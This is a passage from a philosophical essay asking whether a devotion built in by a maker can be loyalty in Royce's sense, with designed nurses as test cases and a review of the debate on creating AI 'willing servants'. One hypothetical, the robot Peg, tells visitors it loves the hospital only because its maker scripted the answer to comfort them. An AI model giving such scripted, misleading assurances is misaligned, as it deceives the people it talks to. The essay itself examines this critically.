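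Unlike Edith's story, these are all about murder. Sripada suspects that readers imagine Bill as still abhorring killing, as nearly everyone does, beneath his trained hatred. Few would imagine that Edith, beneath her love, abhors comforting the sick, so they might well be more willing to call that love her own, even though the tea bypassed her judgement as completely as the pill bypassed the businessman's. If so, people's sense of whether a devotion is someone's own depends partly on whether they approve of it, which would make that sense a poor guide to what Royce meant by a devotion being one's own.

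## Whether devotion fixed by a designer can be loyalty in Royce's sense

The matron's tea altered a woman who already had a life of her own. A person made from nothing would have no earlier life to spoil, so anything wrong with her devotion would have to lie in the devotion itself or in her maker's reasons for producing it. *Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) imagines a device, the Person-o-Matic, that makes a person to almost any specification at the press of a button. It can build the person from metal and plastic or from synthetic DNA, and the buyer can choose the person's appetites and aversions. A person in this sense must have the kind of mind that gives humans their moral standing, but need not have a human body.

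Suppose the matron buys one and orders three nurses. Royce's account supplies five questions to ask about each of them:

1. Does she value the cause herself?
2. Has she assented to it?
3. Does she serve it against desires that pull her elsewhere?
4. Is it her own plan of life?
5. Could she give it up if it turned out to destroy other people's loyalties?

The question about giving up the cause comes from Royce's rule for choosing well, not from his definition of loyalty. A nurse who failed that test might still be loyal, as Ewin's Nazi was.

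### Nora, who could decline

Nora came out of the machine with a strong interest in looking after sick people. The matron also gave her an ordinary range of other tastes, so she enjoys music, hates early mornings and is curious about newspapers. After a few months on the ward she begins spending her free days at the office of the town paper, and the editor offers her a job. She thinks about it for a week and stays at the hospital.

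Nora plainly values the work. It doesn't matter that the matron gave her the interest, because Royce described loyalty as a union of natural interest and free choice, and nobody chooses her natural interests. The machine supplied Nora's impulses, just as Clara's ancestors supplied Clara's. Nora has also assented, even on the most demanding reading of assent, since she had another offer. When the bell rings at five she gets up, though she would rather not, and so shows the self-control that loyalty requires. She still has to make her plan of life, because the interest the matron gave her doesn't determine whether she will become a ward sister, train midwives in the villages, or marry the editor and nurse only in epidemics.

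Now suppose the governors start locking healthy paupers in the fever ward, because the parish pays them for every bed they fill. Husbands lose their wives and children lose their parents. The hospital now supports itself partly by breaking other people's ties, and to that extent it is predatory. Nora is horrified and takes the story to the editor. She can say she is still faithful to nursing, since a nurse who helps infect healthy people is no longer doing a nurse's work.

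When Nora left the machine, she was likely to become loyal, but it would be too generous to call her loyal already. She had never met a patient and had nothing to compare with nursing. Royce warned teachers that loyalty "ought not to be a prematurely forced plant".

The strength of her interest matters too, because the matron could have made it so strong that the newspaper could never have drawn her away. Petersen supposes that the designed people he imagines might be about as unlikely to reason their way out of their work as humans are to reason their way out of eating and sex. He adds that Gandhi managed not to act on his hunger, and that they could do something similar. That is fair, but very few people could match Gandhi's fasts. If Nora could leave only by an effort of that kind, her staying would be poor evidence that she had agreed to stay.

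### Silas, whose reflection always ends in approval

The matron has lost nurses to better offers before, so she orders Silas with an extra feature. He can read, argue and examine his life as well as Nora can, but any consideration against the hospital loses its weight before he reaches a conclusion. He always ends up approving of the hospital, without ever feeling pushed. If a visitor asks whether he has thought about his vocation, he truthfully says that he has, a great deal.

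Silas loves the hospital and believes in its worth. Every day he overcomes his fear of infection and his fondness for his dinner. If Royce meant only this by self-control, Silas has it. George Fletcher's account of loyalty requires slightly more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fletcher thought the basis of loyalty was a conditional fact, that if a competitor "appears and beckons, the loyal will refuse to follow". Silas will certainly refuse the editor's offer, but it hardly beckons, because it loses its appeal as soon as he compares it with the hospital. Kleinig replies to Fletcher that loyalty often involves no competitor, only a burden that someone is willing to bear. Silas bears many burdens, so he fits this description fairly well.

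Silas does badly on assent. Clara's brother was loyal only if learning about the chalk in the flour could have changed his mind. Silas reasons about the hospital, but nothing he learns about it can change his mind, so his reasoning doesn't decide whether he is devoted to it. Frankfurt would not object, since Silas is wholehearted. But Royce wrote that a cause "cannot be merely forced upon me", and that even when a person's station seems to assign her a cause, she has to cooperate in choosing it before her act of loyalty is complete.

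In the locked ward example, Silas reads the same evidence as Nora and disputes none of it. He agrees that the families are suffering but concludes that the hospital still deserves him, all things considered, and goes back to work. Keller's patriot at least has to explain the evidence away, which suggests that he feels its force. Silas's opinion of the hospital doesn't depend on what the hospital is like. This spoils his assent, and it is also why he can't give up the hospital under loyalty to loyalty.

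After thirty years, Clara can't leave for a slight reason, but she could leave if she saw the locked ward, though it would break her heart. This distinguishes her from Silas, even though his admirer might say that she is just as unable to leave, and point out that Royce praised loyal people who felt their cause left them no choice. If thirty years had made her unable to see anything wrong with the ward, she would be in the same condition as Silas, and it would be fair to say that her loyalty had declined into habit.

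Silas's plan of life brings him closest to loyalty in Royce's sense. His days are organised around one purpose, he can say what he lives for, and by Royce's definition of a self he is more fully one person than most people are. But Royce also held that only the person who lives by a plan can justify it to herself. Silas offers justifications, and he would have offered different ones just as sincerely if the facts had been different.

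### Peg and the dog

Peg carries water, turns patients over and writes down temperatures without tiring. The matron had it made without wants, feelings or any point of view on its work. When visitors ask whether it loves the hospital, its voice says yes, because the matron thought this would comfort them.

Peg has no mind with which to value the hospital, so the other questions hardly arise. Its "yes" is not assent. Nothing in Peg pulls it away from its work, so it has nothing to control. If its makers had given it a rule to stop whenever someone locked a ward, the makers, rather than Peg, would be applying Royce's test. Peg is like the watch that Royce was willing to call trustworthy but not loyal.

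Fletcher's dog belongs somewhere between Peg and Silas. It wants both the burglar's steak and its master, so leaving the steak alone shows something like self-control. But a dog that takes the steak betrays nobody, in Fletcher's view, and it doesn't think of guarding the door as a duty it has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same sort of loyalty in a human would count as blind or blinkered, and would probably lead to wrongdoing.

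Betrayal is a useful test for the nurses as well. When Peg drops a patient, the matron sends for a mechanic. When Silas falls asleep on night duty he is ashamed, because he accepts the duty, so he can let the hospital down in a way that the dog can't let down its master. But he could never deliberately turn against the hospital, as Nora could. If she watered the morphine as Mr Pell did, she would be a traitor in Royce's sense, because she had freely embraced the cause she was betraying. The matron can order nurses who are incapable of treason, but they will lack the power to accept or refuse that made Nora loyal.

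The matron knows what she ordered, but a visitor might not, since the makers could have taught Peg to say everything that Nora says. Bales (2024) points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that nobody has a firm account of what gives a being moral standing, so people who build sophisticated machines may also be unsure whether they have built something like Peg or something like Nora.

### Nobody starts with a will of her own

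Royce himself offers the best defence of designed devotion. He called creating a will "one of the largest of your human undertakings" because nobody is born with one. If Clara could make a devotion her own when every part of it came from somebody else, it seems arbitrary to deny that Nora could do the same because all the parts of hers came from one source.

Petersen imagines that, hundreds of millions of years from now, natural selection has produced humans who are born with a passion for art. Nobody would think them less free than people are now. But the Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of them today. If the copy is unfree and the original is free, then two people who are otherwise the same can differ in freedom because of how they came to exist. Petersen finds this very hard to accept. He adds that if God had designed human beings, nobody would conclude that they were not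 really people. He also says that a Labrador retriever's desire to fetch is its own, even though breeders gave it that desire.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleinig makes a similar remark about evolution. Loyalty may have begun as a mechanism that helped groups survive, but that origin doesn't discredit what it has become for beings who can reflect.

Someone who holds the historical view could answer that exact copies sometimes differ, as a perfect forgery differs from a banknote. But a banknote is worth something because of who issued it, and nobody has shown that a person's will depends on its origin in that way. When Nora weighed the newspaper against the ward, she used her own judgement, just as Clara had used hers.

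The argument supports Nora's case but not Silas's. If chance had produced a man whose every reflection ended in approval of the hospital, his assent would be as empty as Silas's. A natural origin therefore does not make a devotion sound, even if design does not make it suspect.

### What upbringing leaves to chance

The best case against designed devotion starts from the fact that upbringing is inefficient at fixing a person's devotion. Royce says society gives a young person customs, work, laws and advice but "no one overmastering ideal", and the training Clara's parents gave her for the bakery also equipped her to leave it. A designer, by contrast, can offer one plan and leave out any trait that might have led to rebellion against it.

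This should worry Royce more than most philosophers, because on his account loyalty resolves a conflict between a person's self-will and other people's demands. If a designer makes someone without that conflict, the devotion she gives him has nothing to resolve. Silas does what the hospital asks without ever having wanted his own way about it, so he has the obedience Royce described but not the self-will that loyalty is supposed to reconcile with it.

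But the argument doesn't rule out design in general. Royce says only that revolt is what "normally happens to most of us", and Clara's brother never revolted. A designer could also include a revolt. The matron might order another Silas who spends his first year sulking and calling the hospital a prison, then sees its worth on a date she has fixed in advance. He would have the right sort of history but no more say than the first Silas. He would need a revolt that could have ended with his leaving.

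A designer could also leave matters as open as parents do. The matron gave Nora several interests and didn't determine which would become strongest. Parents have little choice, because they can't control what a child makes of her lessons. The matron had to choose to leave this open, and since she is short of nurses, she will be tempted not to do it again.

### A girl in a closed valley

Parents can come close to the matron's kind of control. Ruth grew up in a sect of forty families in a mountain valley. The elders choose everyone's trade and spouse, allow one book, and treat doubt as an illness that the whole congregation prays over until the doubter recovers. Ruth, who keeps the bees, is devout and happy at twenty and has never met an outsider.

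Ruth's elders have offered her one plan and done their best to prevent revolt. It would be too harsh to conclude that she isn't loyal, because the same reasoning would rule out most people who have grown up in a village with one church and one way of making a living. Nor would that conclusion suit Royce, who told his listeners to respect loyalty wherever they found it. But the defence of designed devotion, that the source of a devotion never matters because everybody's devotion comes from somewhere, is too lenient with the elders. They pray over doubters, which surely gives some reason to wonder whether Ruth has consented to anything.

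Suppose a lost pedlar brings a letter into the valley from a couple whose small son disappeared six years ago. The elders had said the boy was a foundling, but in fact they had taken him. Ruth may burn the letter. Or she may hide it under a hive, sleep badly for a month and then ask about it in front of the whole congregation. She can do this because the elders, to make her obedient, had to teach her to read and to care about the truth, and because their prayers never quite got rid of her curiosity. If she does ask, then her approval of the sect was always open to evidence, and she had been loyal all along, though to a worse cause than she knew.

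If Ruth is so deeply afraid that she can't take in what the letter says, then she is at present much like Silas, and it is doubtful that she ever assented. Nobody in the valley, perhaps not even Ruth herself, could have told which of the two she was before the pedlar came.

Bales observes that a child born to parents in an extremely repressive society would, in any realistic case, still have much more autonomy than a being whose only desires are to serve. Ruth's case shows why, because the elders had to work against something already in her. They hurt her in doing so, whereas the matron never hurt Silas, because there was no earlier Silas to hurt. Yet Ruth is much more likely than Silas to be loyal.

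### What the rule asks of a maker

Loyalty to loyalty seems at first to require the matron to keep pressing buttons, since Royce restates the rule as "Do what you can to make men loyal". On the totalling reading, a town with a thousand nurses like Silas would be a moral triumph. The respecting reading, which ruled out the youth worker's interference with the lifeboatmen, doesn't obviously forbid the matron's actions, because a new nurse has no existing loyalty for her to break up.

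But if Silas's devotion isn't loyalty, a thousand copies of him add no loyalty to the world, and the matron deserves credit only for Nora. Royce recommends trying to make people "loyal to causes of their own". A maker could do this, much as good parents do, by giving someone interests, good judgement and a first job, and by letting her hear about other jobs.

Silas might still inspire other people to be loyal, but Royce's scholar friend inspired him by "the example of his free sacrifice". Edith might find Silas's long nights inspiring until she learned how the matron had ordered him, and then she would probably admire the workmanship instead.

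Royce writes that a fellow man is "an instrument for the furtherance of the cause of universal loyalty", and that this is a reason to care about his welfare. He wanted his listeners to think of themselves in the same way, each as the "reasonable", "willing" and "devoted" instrument of a cause. The matron might take the first remark as permission to manufacture instruments, but the second applies to her as well, because leaders are instruments too. So it matters a great deal whether she serves the hospital herself. If she gets up at five as Nora does, they are fellow-servants. If she orders nurses so that she can live at the seaside on the fees, she is only their owner, and they are unknowingly working for her income.

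Even if the matron is as devoted as anyone, it is hard to say that Silas is living his own plan. Royce's judge learned his ideal from earlier judges, but we wouldn't say he is living their plan, because he can criticise the ideal and he can resign. Silas may have ideas of his own, such as a way to ventilate the ward that the matron would never have found. But she decided before he existed that he would spend his life on the ward, and he can't reconsider that decision, so he is filling in the details of her plan. He will go on with it even if she dies or comes to think she was wrong.

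### The debate about willing servants

Philosophers who discuss such makers have mostly asked whether it would be wrong to create artificial people who want to do work that others dislike. Petersen thinks it might well be permissible. His main example is a person with a built-in love of freshly washed and folded laundry. Because she would be pursuing her own ends, people who gave her their washing would not violate Kant's ban on using a person merely as a means. As a person she could reflect on her desires, and if she reasoned her way out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue. If she still loved it but everybody else took up nudism, people would have a duty to dirty some clothes for her to wash.

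This is considerate, but it shows that the launderer isn't loyal in Royce's sense. Clara would be delighted if typhoid disappeared, even though she would lose her work. A launderer who needs people to dirty the sheets again has an appetite for washing and isn't devoted to anyone's having clean sheets. She has no cause, although she may be perfectly happy.

Petersen also discusses Mark Walker's example of a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after two particular children. The nanny comes closer to loyalty, since a family is the kind of tie Royce had in mind. Walker objected that her makers would deprive her of the ability to carry out "a life plan of its own choosing". Petersen answers that anyone who accepts making a person with an equally strong desire to sculpt can't object to the nanny on grounds of autonomy. Petersen is right that the content of the desire makes no difference to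 autonomy. But Walker's objection could apply to the sculptor too, if the sculptor's makers had arranged that she could never seriously consider doing anything else.

Bales argues against making willing servants, even in the most favourable case he can think of. His servants are AI systems about as clever as humans. They enjoy their work, do nothing immoral, may leave whenever they like and never had other desires for anyone to erase. But they have no desires unconnected with serving. Bales thinks such a being hardly governs itself, because it wants to clean a room only because some human wants it clean. He compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain.

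Royce could agree about the wife, since a woman who merely carries out her husband's wishes is devoted to him rather than to their marriage. Similarly, a servant who treats whatever somebody wants as a reason to do it has a master but no cause. Most willing servants would therefore fail Royce's definition of loyalty, however they came to be willing.

Bales also thinks that such servants lack self-respect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whose 2020 chapter he discusses, had made this charge mainly against servants who would give up their own existence to satisfy a trivial human wish. Royce's captain is also ready to die, but he would do it for the people on board, and nobody would admire him for dying to satisfy a passenger's trivial wish. Bales extends the charge to servants who are never asked for such sacrifices. He thinks they fail to respond to their own value because their lives revolve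 around their masters' desires, while their masters' lives revolve around something else.

This is awkward for Royce, who says that loyal people have found themselves "worthless in their own eyes" except as willing instruments of their cause. He also calls self-cultivation worthless if it is unrelated to loyalty. Silas could say all of this about himself. Royce can reply that a cause, unlike a master, has no whims, and that serving the House of Commons gave Lenthall the nerve to defy a king. This would not satisfy Bales, who thinks there would be something wrong even with creating beings to be "mere hammers in the hands of morality". He is right that a person's value can't depend entirely on her usefulness to a cause, however good the cause is.

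Bales also objects to how the servants come to exist. He thinks that choosing someone's desires damages her autonomy if the maker marks her out as subservient, though he rejects the philosopher Musiał's claim that it always does. He supports this partly with Mele's idea that people can have desires they are unable to shed. Humans may be born with some desires like this, such as those for food and warmth, but they also have many that they can change. A being with nothing but a fixed desire to serve has no such freedom. Bales takes this to support Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal that designers should leave the values of such beings open, which would in effect let the matron make Nora but not Silas.

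However, one of his remarks could count against Nora too. Bales says that a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, whatever the desires are, and the matron made Nora because she was short of nurses. But farmers have often had another child because they needed help with the harvest, and a daughter's love of the farm is no less her own when she learns this. Bales suspects that a designer can preserve a new being's autonomy by keeping its flourishing in mind and leaving it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish. The matron can want Nora to have a good life as well as wanting a good nurse.

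Chomanski argues that the criminal law should not stop people from making artificial servants with humanlike moral status, except perhaps extremely servile ones, though he thinks making such servants may well be immoral. He accepts that they would be autonomous on some views of autonomy, and that making them might do more good than harm. He objects to the maker's attitude, which he regards as manipulative, a vice of the kind Aristotle described. A maker can be manipulative even though nobody exists yet for her to manipulate, just as a man who steams open his neighbour's letter is a snoop even if he finds a blank sheet.

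If the fault is in the maker's character, it needn't affect the servant's loyalty. Nora could be truly loyal to a hospital whose matron had manipulative reasons for making her, just as people can be sincere members of a club whose founder only pretended to believe in it. The members would have good reason to resent the founder but might still decide the club was worth keeping.

The matron might finally say that she has wronged nobody, because Silas would not have existed if she had ordered a different nurse. Petersen makes this point about his launderer. He allows that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, if the sculptor's life would be better, but he sees nothing wrong with making both. He argues that if it were wrong to add a worthwhile life that was less than the best, people would have to stop most animals from breeding.

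Bales replies that people can do wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if the new dish does her no harm. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child would rather be a slave than never have lived. The example is powerful, but slaves are usually miserable, and Silas is happy.

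Neither philosopher is sure of his conclusion. Petersen sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends, though he distrusts such feelings because people have so often had them about anyone unlike themselves. Bales worries that autonomy may matter only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture.

Loyalty to loyalty gives the matron no reason not to make Silas as long as the hospital does nothing wrong, since he neither adds to the loyalty in the world nor reduces it. Royce's account of the will gives her a better reason, because it leaves each person to decide for herself what she is living for. Silas can ask what he is living for, but the matron made sure that nothing he learned would ever affect his answer.
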